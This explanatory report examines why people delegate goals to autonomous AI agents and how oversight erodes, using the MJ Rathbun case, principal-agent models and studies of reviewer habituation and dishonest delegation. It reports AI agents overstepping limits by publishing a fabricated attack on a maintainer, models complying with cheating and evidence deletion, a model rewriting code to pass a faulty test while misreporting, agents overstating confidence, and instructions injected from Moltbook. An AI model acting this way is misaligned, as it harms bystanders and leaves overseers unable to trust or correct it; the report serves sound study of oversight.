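# Delegating Goals to Autonomous AI Agents: Why Principals Do It and How Control Is Lost

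## What it means to give an AI agent a goal and leave it to act

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, using tools that act on the world, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Goal delegation means that a person, firm or state gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the means. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) contrasts "copilots", which produce content on request, with "autopilots", which act for their users. His example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. That instruction specifies little beyond the goal and the budget, leaving open which platforms the agent may use, when it must check with the user, whether it may hire other agents and how the user could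 step in.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, closed the request. The project requires new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change, because poor contributions from coding agents had begun to strain its reviewers. The agent then wrote and published a blog post about Shambaugh. According to his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the post attributed the rejection to ego and fear of competition, drew on a search through his past work and personal information, and presented invented details as fact.

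The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free software program. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a permanent background process on the user's own machine that connects to messaging services and carries out tasks on its own.

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh quotes the statement in the last instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. By this account, the operator gave the agent its own accounts and a virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from the operator's own data), and switched it between models from several companies. The agent's broad purpose was to find bugs in open-source scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator told it to set its own scheduled reminders for almost everything and to keep a public blog, which the operator could read instead of receiving messages.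 When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reviewing it before it was published, and recalls giving one piece of guidance, "you should act more professional", after the agent reported the bad reactions.

Nobody has independently confirmed any of this. Outsiders have activity logs only from GitHub, the code-sharing site where the agent worked, and the personality file that the operator released could be incomplete or made up. The operator has since deleted the agent's virtual machine and server (Slashdot, *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted*, 2026), so a later check is probably impossible. Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent wrote the post without instruction, review or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human posed as an AI. He supports the first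 explanation with the GitHub records in his third post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces. They show 59 hours of activity, day and night, with the attack eight hours in. But Shambaugh concedes that the operator could have sent a message at any time during those hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it believable that the agent acted autonomously and added that anyone could easily prompt an agent to do the same thing.

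If the operator ordered the post, the agent merely carried out an instruction. The case is an example of delegating a goal only if Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, and the operator set a goal while the agent came up with the post as a way to pursue it.

### Principal, agent, goal and resources

If it is right, the anonymous operator was the principal, meaning the person, firm or state that sets an agent's goal and on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent, MJ Rathbun, is a little harder to identify, because the operator kept changing the underlying language model. A process on a machine, some text files and a set of accounts persisted through those changes, and together they made up the agent that chose and carried out steps. Its goal was to repair scientific software. Its resources, meaning whatever it could use without asking again, included the virtual machine, a GitHub account,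 a website, access to several companies' models and the ability to schedule its own next activity.

An agent can use the resources it is given for purposes its operator didn't intend. The operator set up the blog for progress reports, but the agent used it to publish an attack on a stranger.

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics and law, where they describe people. In the American legal definition that Kolt cites, an agent is a person who consents to act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Software does not consent, so it is called an agent only by analogy. The requirement of control still applies to software, and principals exercise that control from day to day through supervision.

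### Supervision, and the power to revoke

A principal can supervise an agent by approving an action before it happens, monitoring the work as it goes on, or reviewing the result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat each method as suited to different situations. Reviewing results takes little effort. Monitoring takes more, but they think it essential for long-running or critical tasks. High-stakes actions call for human approval beforehand. The choice depends largely on whether somebody can undo the action, as with drafting an email but not sending it.

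MJ Rathbun's operator relied on review rather than prior approval. The agent brought comments to the operator, who dismissed this chance to approve its actions in advance. This was less reckless for code than it sounds, because a fix does nothing until a maintainer accepts it. Commenters on Hacker News quote the operator as reasoning that, at worst, maintainers could close a request and block the account. The maintainers were in effect doing the operator's prior approval without pay. Nobody filled that role for the blog, so the post was already public by the time the operator could read it.

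Being able to watch an agent is different from being able to cancel or change the delegation. Shambaugh watched the agent closely, even tracking the hours it was active, but had no way to stop it. The operator hardly looked at what it was doing but could have stopped it at any moment. The operator therefore still had control, in the sense of being able to direct, limit or stop the system, but did not use it for six days after the post appeared.

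Nobody else could use it. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes OpenClaw as storing everything on the user's machine, with no central server, and Shambaugh noted that no company could shut such agents down. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers, which would invalidate an agent's credentials as soon as its behaviour looked anomalous. That would allow revocation without anyone watching, though someone would first have to configure the detector to treat a hostile blog post as an anomaly. Revocation also cannot undo what an agent has already done. Deleting the virtual machine stopped further posts, but people had already read the first one.

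### Tools, fixed rules and abandoned systems

A person using a tool chooses each step, while fixed-rule automation follows steps that someone chose in advance. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction between "atomic execution", in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, and "open-ended delegation", in which it has the authority to break an objective into parts and pursue sub-goals. An abandoned system may operate in any of these ways, but it no longer has a principal.

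A thermostat has something like a goal, a temperature, and nobody supervises it from minute to minute. But it can only switch the heating on or off, and its designer decided when it does so. Lack of supervision alone therefore doesn't make something goal delegation. The boundary is a matter of degree, because a language model also follows rules, though far more complicated ones fixed by training. A workable test is whether the principal could have listed the possible actions beforehand. A thermostat's owner can do so in one line, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator claims not to know, even in hindsight, why the agent responded to a closed request with a takedown.

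A trading algorithm can follow a fixed rule or pursue a delegated goal. A program that sells a share whenever its price drops 5% below what the owner paid follows a fixed rule, as a thermostat does, even though it may act faster than any human and may ruin its owner. An owner delegates a goal by giving a program an account and telling it to make as much profit as it can by December, with the choice of instruments and timing left open. The sum at risk could be the same in both cases. A program that learns its own strategy but can only buy or sell one particular share falls between the two, because its owner can list its possible actions but can't predict when it will take them.

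Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a failing set of tests pass overnight. This is goal delegation with review afterwards, and the wording of the instruction leaves room for the agent to either repair the fault or delete the tests. The possible damage depends mostly on the resources the agent has. If it had only a copy of the code, the programmer can discard the night's work in the morning. If it had the password to the live customer database, discarding the work may not undo the damage. How much a principal delegates is a separate choice from how much the principal supervises. If the programmer had stayed up and approved every command, this would still have been goal delegation, because the agent would still have proposed the steps.

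The last test is an agent whose owner has died. An OpenClaw process runs as long as the machine has power and the model account has credit, so its behaviour need not change when the owner dies. But the person who could change the goal or stop the agent is gone. If an heir finds the machine and the passwords, the agent has a new principal. If not, it is an abandoned system that follows a dead person's instructions until the money runs out. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an agent has a principal or has been abandoned. Before the operator's statement, Shambaugh could not have known whether MJ Rathbun had a careless owner or none.

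### One agent, several principals

Most agents answer to a chain of principals. A developer trains the model and sets limits on it, an operator configures it for some purpose, and a user gives it tasks. For a bank's customer-service assistant, these are an AI company, the bank and the customer. MJ Rathbun's operator was also its user, but the model still received other people's instructions. The text that OpenClaw feeds to a model shows these layers of instructions.

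That text begins with standing instructions from OpenClaw's developers. The example in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) states that the model has "no independent goals" and should prioritise safety and human oversight, though the February version may have read differently. OpenClaw then appends seven files from the user's workspace (*MacAgentBench*, 2026). One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. The copy that MJ Rathbun's operator released includes the line "Don't stand down" and, after two short prohibitions, "Everything else is fair game". The model therefore receives the developers' cautious instructions and the operator's bolder ones in the same prompt, and what the agent does depends on how the model weighs them.

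It isn't certain that the operator wrote those lines, either. The file invites the agent to update it. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" was added, and commenters on Hacker News quote a guess that the file drifted after the operator connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The guess is convenient for the operator, but drift of this kind is possible. *Form Without Function* explains that an agent that joins Moltbook fetches a file of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and carries them out. Moltbook is not a principal, since MJ Rathbun was not working on its behalf, but its text reaches the model in much the same way as a principal's, and the model has to tell them apart.

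The chain can also grow at the other end. OpenClaw's standing instructions recommend starting a sub-agent for long or complex tasks, and a sub-agent may start others. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if A delegates to B and B to C, A may have an agreement with B but none with C, and often cannot observe C at all. They propose that each agent pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs, and that B send A signed reports on C's work. A has then delegated supervision too, and relies on B's ability to do it.

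### Choices that depend on other people's choices

Matplotlib requires a human in the loop because many people send it machine-written code, not because of one operator. How much each person gains by leaving an agent unsupervised depends partly on what the others do. Game theory is the study of such situations.

Suppose Anna and Ben each run a coding agent that submits fixes to the same volunteer project. Each can check the agent's code first or let the agent submit it unchecked. Checking takes an evening, but unchecked code wears out the reviewers, on whom both depend. The numbers are invented payoffs for the two players. The first is how good an outcome is for Anna and the second is how good it is for Ben, counting everything they care about.

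| | Ben checks | Ben sends unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna checks** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anna sends unchecked** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the best result, given what the other does. If Ben checks, Anna's best response is to send unchecked, because 4 is more than 3. If Ben sends unchecked, her best response is still to send unchecked, because 2 is more than 1. A choice that is best whatever the other player does is dominant, so sending unchecked is dominant for Anna, and for Ben too, since the table is symmetric. Both therefore end up with 2. This outcome is an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium), a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both would get 3 if they both checked, but each could then gain by switching to sending unchecked. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player has a dominant choice but both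 do worse when both make it than when neither does.

Small changes to the payoffs can turn the dilemma into a different game. If the project penalises unchecked code by an amount *f*, sending unchecked pays 4 − *f* against a rival who checks and 2 − *f* against one who doesn't, while checking still pays 3 and 1. For any *f* above 1, checking is dominant and the dilemma disappears. But suppose the penalty is 2 and the reviewers can identify a careless sender only when the other sender is careful. Then sending unchecked pays 2 against a careful rival, less than the 3 from checking, and 2 against a careless one, more than the 1 from checking. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both check and one in which neither does. The payoffs alone don't determine which of them Anna and Ben will reach.

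An equilibrium is stable, but it may not be good for the players, and it doesn't account for anyone else's interests. The reviewers are not players, so their lost evenings count only as far as Anna and Ben care about them. In the table, Anna and Ben also make the moves themselves. If each leaves the decision to an agent, Anna chooses instructions rather than moves, and her payoff depends on the moves that both agents make.

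## When supervision costs more than it saves

Anna, in the example above, sends her agent's code unchecked partly because checking it takes an evening. An agent may work faster than its principal, handle more tasks at once and know things the principal doesn't, but all three advantages shrink if a person has to approve every step. If an agent takes 600 steps in an hour and a person needs one minute to judge each, full review takes ten hours, and the agent is idle for most of that time. If the reviewer also rejects whatever they can't follow, the agent's extra knowledge is wasted too.

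### When a review pays for itself

A principal who counts only their own costs should review an action if error rate × detection rate × the loss from an error exceeds the cost of the review. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The rule assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss and that reviewers never block a good action.

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of its actions, each error costs the principal 1,000, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. If reviewing an action costs 10, each review saves only 0.01 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 7 on average, so the principal stops reviewing. Review would save money only if each error cost more than about 1,430.

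Now suppose that the same error also costs other people 9,000. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. A review is then worth 70 to society and still costs 10, but the principal drops it because only 7 of the 70 goes to the principal. Better agents don't close this gap. With the other numbers fixed, review is worth its cost to society at any error rate above about 0.14%, but to the principal only above 1.43%. If an agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, its principal therefore stops checking it, even though the checks would still benefit society.

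Bearing just 5% of the external loss would change the principal's mind, because it would raise the value of a review to just over 10. But someone would have to identify the principal first, and MJ Rathbun's operator is still anonymous.

A principal can also review only some actions. Suppose that half of all errors fall in an easily recognised tenth of the actions, such as payments and deletions. The error rate there is 5% and a review saves 35, so even a selfish principal gains from reviewing that tenth. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, recommends rules of this kind, including a ban on certain actions. It also recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's work, which reduce the loss from an error instead of raising the detection rate. Selective review doesn't remove the externality, because the principal will choose to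 review the actions that are risky for the principal.

The 70% detection rate may be too high. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who judged an agent's actions as permission prompts appeared approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. At the resulting detection rate of about 60%, the review in the example saves 6. Participants who had written their own permission policies approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were still asked about, which would reduce the saving to about 3. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and people may check more carefully when their own files are at risk.

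### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

Principals often keep the right to approve actions that they don't have time to understand. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, an agent looks for a project to propose and the principal chooses how much effort to spend on learning about the options. A principal who learns enough picks the project that suits them best. Otherwise, the principal approves whatever the agent proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. The agent then has real authority, although the principal could overrule it at any time.

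The same holds for approval prompts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a human's approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the firm's policy states. It suggests checking how long reviewers take, how often they reject or edit proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted as a test. Approval is more likely to become a formality when time is short. Aghion and Tirole show that principals investigate a project less before agreeing to it if it will lose its value sooner, and principals who use an agent for its speed have usually put themselves under that time pressure.

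Rubber-stamping is sensible only if the agent's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing, as the basic model assumes. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the serious candidates would lose the principal money, an uninformed principal should approve a project only after seeing evidence that it is not that one. MJ Rathbun's operator did not ask for such evidence.

In the model, a principal may also gain by staying uninformed, because agents put less work into finding projects if they expect to be overruled. In an invented example that fits the model's equations, the principal's best project is worth 100 to them, the agent's favourite is worth 80, and the agent's chance of finding its favourite equals the chance that the principal stays uninformed. A principal who never investigates gets 80, because the agent always finds its favourite. A principal who learns the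 facts half the time gets 100 in that half, which contributes 50 to the average. In the other half, the agent finds its favourite only half the time, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 20. The average is 70, before subtracting the cost of investigating.

So the principal would like to promise not to check the agent's work. But the agent knows that once the work is done, a quick check might let the principal replace a project worth 80 with one worth 100. A principal with too many subordinates can make the promise credibly because they don't have time to check. Aghion and Tirole say a manager who merely promised to play golf instead wouldn't be believed, and they conclude that the best organisations always overload their managers somewhat.

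This argument may not apply to AI agents, because a language model has no obvious reason to work less hard when someone might overrule it. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring models, in which everybody knows beforehand what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, and closer checking always improves behaviour. The risk that a coding agent will delete the tests instead of repairing the fault looks more like a monitoring problem. Principals who leave AI agents alone therefore probably save time but gain less from encouraging initiative than managers of people do. The point about information holds whatever motivates the agent.

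The company that trained the model can also hold some of the real authority. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still give final approval. Park compared versions of an open model before and after the training that instils a vendor's values, and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. A firm can rewrite its prompts but usually can't change that training.

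### When handing over the decision beats asking for advice

If the agent knows more, the principal could ask it and then decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that delegating is better for the principal than asking, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

In a hypothetical example, a firm has to set a budget, and any figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be right. Only the agent knows the right figure, and its goal is always to spend 10 more than that. If the firm delegates, it overspends by 10. If it decides without consulting the agent, it picks 50 and is wrong by 25 on average.

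If the firm asks the agent for the right figure and then decides for itself, it does worse than if it delegates. The agent would add 10 to the figure if the firm took its report at face value, and more if the firm subtracted 10, so the firm can believe only a vague answer. The agent can credibly report whether the right figure is above or below 30, and the firm then sets 65 or 15. (At exactly 30 the agent wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to misreport on either side.) The firm is then wrong by 14.5 on average, compared with 10 under delegation. If the agent wanted 30 more than the right figure instead of 10, the firm would be wrong by 30 under delegation, and it should ignore the agent and pick 50.

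Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because an agent facing a veto proposes what the principal will accept, and so reveals less of what it knows. Approving each action of an AI agent is a kind of veto, so the result is evidence against routine approval. But the exception matters more for AI agents than for division managers, because a principal can seldom rule out an extreme conflict with an AI agent.

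Adding a third party can reverse Dessein's ranking of delegation above keeping the decision. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister receives a junior official's information through a senior official with the opposite bias. For some degrees of disagreement, the minister does better by keeping the decision, because the senior official's filtering makes the junior's reports more useful.

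### Delegating to an agent whose goals are uncertain

In the models of Aghion and Tirole and of Dessein, the principal knows how far the agent's interests differ from their own, but the principal of an AI agent generally doesn't. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat the size of this difference as a further uncertainty. They judge an agent by its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its goals match the principal's) and its reach (which actions and problems are open to it).

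In one of their examples, Alice decides whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. On her own she should always open it, for an average of 2. If Bob decides for her, he can first rule out one value that isn't in the box. A Bob who wanted what Alice wants would raise her average to about 2.33. But this Bob values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she doesn't know which, so he sometimes opens a box he should leave shut or leaves shut one he should open. Over the twelve equally likely cases, Alice averages about 1.92, slightly less than she gets alone, because Bob's misalignment lowers her average by 0.42 while his knowledge raises it by only 0.33.

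Reach can matter more than beliefs or goals. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but Alice can reach three boxes and Bob can reach five, including the two best. By a direct count, Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob about 1.9, so she should delegate even if he keeps up to about 1.2 each time. More reach can also make things worse. The coding agent with the password to the live customer database has more reach than one with a copy of the code, but some of the extra problems it can run into are disasters.

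In a third example, Bob is more afraid of losses than Alice, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should hire him for a fee of $50. But he earns her only about $23 on average before the fee, and the score they report for him matches a calculation that leaves the fee out. He would be worth hiring at $20, so the example still supports the general point that an agent with different goals can be worth its fee.

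Herrmann and colleagues' main formal result is that a principal can rationally delegate every possible decision to an agent only if, on learning what the agent believes and wants, the principal would come to agree with its preferences. Delegating one kind of task requires much less, because the agent's accuracy or reach can make up for imperfect alignment. This adds a reason for caution to the older models, since a good record on one kind of task doesn't justify handing over everything. They suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but accept that this works less well as the stakes rise.

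The principal could also ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this choice. If a task is worth *r*, doing it oneself takes effort worth *e* and the agent charges *c*, the principal should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*. For a task worth 100, with effort worth 30 and a fee of 5, the threshold is 75%. But an agent that is paid each time the principal delegates gains by overstating its chances, and honest reporting is never an equilibrium in the paper's game. When a language model played the agent and was told the true odds, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. The game was simulated and had the incentive built in, but the result is still a warning against letting an agent decide which of its own actions need review.

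### What users of one company's agents do

The evidence on how much people supervise agents comes largely from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's Claude AI models from late 2025 and early 2026. It followed whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and examined about a million separate tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that customers had built on the models.

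By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Most turns lasted under a minute, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January.

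Of the individual tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for minimal ones (87%). The review rule predicts this difference if complex tasks take more effort to review. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, but also suggests that experienced users, who supervise differently, may bring more of the complex tasks.

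These figures have several weaknesses. Claude did the classifying, and the researchers found that it sometimes reported a human where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Long coding jobs count for more because they make many tool calls. The session data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. The rise from 20% to 40% may therefore partly reflect the kind of person who uses an agent that much, not only the effect of experience.

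Anthropic's data also cover only its own models. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, offers a comparison, although the relevant sessions are again from Claude Code. It reports that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and did so even when they left all the code writing to the agent. These users were plainly paying attention, but the code written that way still introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, against 0.15 when human and agent wrote together and 0.12 when the human wrote alone.

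*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by several companies' agents. From their earlier reviews to their later ones, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have grown careless, or the code may have got better. To help tell which, the study compared 108 reviewers across different agents, since an improvement in one agent should raise approvals for that agent alone. That comparison can't rule out an improvement in all the agents at once, and coding agents did improve generally.

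### Whether using agents wears away the skill to oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight depends on, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its human operator is to take over when it fails.

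They describe two processes, a quick one that affects attention and a slow one that affects skill. Agents produce more text and more actions than anyone can follow and repeatedly ask for approval, so users learn to stop reading. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code which passes its tests is correct. Over time, people who no longer do the work lose the knowledge needed to judge it, and beginners may never acquire it.

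The argument about attention is fairly well supported, and the rising approval rates fit it. The argument about skill is more of an extrapolation, because much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people using chatbots for tasks such as essay writing, where one early study found reduced brain connectivity. To show that agents erode the skill of overseeing agents, researchers would need to test how well the same overseers catch planted errors over months or years, and compare them with people who had kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper does not report such a trial.

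If they are right, the review rule is too simple because it ignores each review's value as training for later ones. Suppose the detection rate in the earlier example falls from 70% to 35% as reviewers lose practice. A review then saves 3.5 instead of 7, which gives the principal another reason to drop it, and less practice could lower the detection rate further. A firm that counted the training value might keep some reviews that currently cost more than they save. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep up their skills in the work itself, and that developers build deliberate pauses into the agents. A firm has less reason to pay for training if its reviewers may leave for a competitor.

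### Reluctance to delegate

Many principals delegate less than the argument so far would suggest. Even among the most experienced users in Anthropic's data, more than half of sessions had some manual approval. Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey of practitioners that Anthropic cites, found that the agents firms deploy tend to be simple and supervised by people. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. As evidence, it mentions an estimate that one of its models could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while almost all turns in Claude Code are far shorter. Anthropic concedes that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one measures how difficult a task is for a human and the other measures how long the agent runs.

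This reluctance counts against the view that the burden of supervision alone will push people into leaving agents unsupervised, but it is less of a problem for the review rule. A principal who doesn't know an agent's error rate, or who fears a very large loss, has good reason to keep checking. The rule only predicts that principals will check less as they learn that errors are rare or do little harm. Anthropic's data on its own staff fit this prediction. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Outside software the change may come more slowly, because a lawyer or doctor often can't check an agent's work without redoing much of it.

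Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee their agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. That would explain why automatic approval and interruptions rise together. Aghion and Tirole call this kind of arrangement contingent delegation: the agent may start without permission, and the principal goes to the trouble of stopping it if the loss looks large enough. This can be a sensible way to save attention. A programmer who reads the finished change and runs the tests may well catch more mistakes than one who clicks through two hundred approval prompts.

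The interruption figures support this only modestly, however. When Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to go on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. One hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* is that developers who watch and interrupt read approval requests less closely, so that one kind of supervision partly replaces the other.

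Stepping in also requires the user to be present and the action to be slow enough to stop or possible to undo. Only 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions. A typical example is sending an email to a customer. Someone watching a coding agent will stop it from wrecking their own project but has much less reason to stop it from wasting a stranger's time.

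## Delegation that distances the principal from the act

Besides saving time, a principal who leaves an agent unwatched may profit from conduct that they would neither order nor carry out themselves. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through a freelance website to register a company and organise its meetings. Weeks later the user checks on the agent and is shocked, having never intended to break the law.

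If the user keeps the money, the vague instruction has helped them in ways a precise one could not have. It gives them moral distance, because they never chose to defraud anyone and can still think of themselves as honest. It may also give them reputational distance, if friends and customers blame the software, and legal distance, if a court finds them less liable than if they had run the scheme themselves, or not liable at all. Each kind of distance can occur without the others. A company may lose a lawsuit over its agent while its managers feel no guilt, and a user who secretly hoped for a fraud may feel guilty but be impossible to convict.

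Distance is a reason to delegate only if a vague goal makes people more willing to accept dishonest gains, the agent produces those gains without a clear order, and people delegate partly because of this. The evidence is much better for the first two conditions than for the last.

### Reporting dice through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested moral distance with a standard measure of cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one US cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents. Reporting a six every time earned 60.

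The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four conditions. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report them.

| Condition | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the program should report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
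| Goal dial | Picked one of seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures for those who did.

The 15% figure is less dramatic than it looks because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest. Someone who turned the dial at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven, and some participants may have chosen a middle setting without thinking of it as lying. The way cheating was counted probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because people who used the dial or the training data were also more likely to cheat fully. But the size of the drop depends on the dial's design.

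Köbis and colleagues were surprised that about a quarter of participants cheated when they had to give the program explicit rules, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves. A participant who told the program to report a six whenever the die showed a one could hardly deny asking for a lie. People seem to find it easier to lie if a machine makes the false report, and easier still if they don't have to spell out the lie.

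Most people instruct today's agents in ordinary language, so the study closest to real use is one in which 390 participants wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. Participants classified about 25% of the instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, people intended machine agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents, at an average of 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

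However, ordinary language can be as vague as a dial. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers compare telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with asking them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it. Scientific American quotes what appears to be a participant's instruction, which ends by hinting that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Independent raters classed 40% of the instructions as dishonest, while the writers admitted to only 25%. The raters also saw many more requests for partial cheating than the writers did. The writers may have judged their own instructions leniently, as one would expect if vague wording protects people's view of themselves.

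### Agents that go along with it

A principal who hints at fraud to an employee risks a refusal. Köbis and colleagues paid 975 people to act as agents and follow the instructions they received. When asked to cheat fully, about half refused and reported honestly. Three language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. Compliance was lower in the tax experiment, where the tax went to the Red Cross, but each model still complied more than half the time.

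The researchers then tested three warnings: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They tried each one both in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and at the end of the user's message. All six versions stopped GPT-4 from cheating in most cases. With the other three models, only the flat prohibition at the end of the user's message did so. That remedy is hard to apply widely because somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating and explicitly forbid it, and a principal who wants deniability won't do that.

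All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and no direct replication with newer ones seems to be public. In the nearest later test, reported in *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models to protect a fictional firm's profits and obey its chief executive. The executive then asked the model to delete the messages of a whistleblower who had discovered fraud and was lying injured in the basement. In ten runs per model, seven models deleted the messages every time and four never did. This was one invented scenario, and the models may have recognised it as a test. But one of the four was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had complied with nearly every request to lie about dice. A model's refusal to cover up violence is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse to help with small frauds.

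In both experiments, somebody asked for the wrongdoing. A principal who wants distance would rather not ask, and some current models cheat unprompted. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) set coding tasks that no agent could complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120, each time by rewriting its solution to satisfy the faulty test, and explained the conflict clearly in only 19 of those cases. A principal who read only that all the tests passed would have been told the truth and had no reason to ask questions. Interviewing the model first wouldn't have revealed the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of the paper's written dilemmas.

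Models differ so much in how often they cheat that choosing a model can amount to choosing how much cheating to accept. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents whose peer stayed silent cheated at rates ranging from 0% for the two Claude models to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. A firm that tries several models and keeps the one with the best results may unintentionally select one that cheats. Some principals may do so deliberately. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past die reports, people preferred the dishonest agents.

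### Delegation in a group that shares a risk

Delegation can also accompany better behaviour. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) gave people in groups of six 40 units of experimental money each. In each of ten rounds, every player paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reached 120, the players kept whatever they had left; otherwise they had a 90% chance of losing it all.

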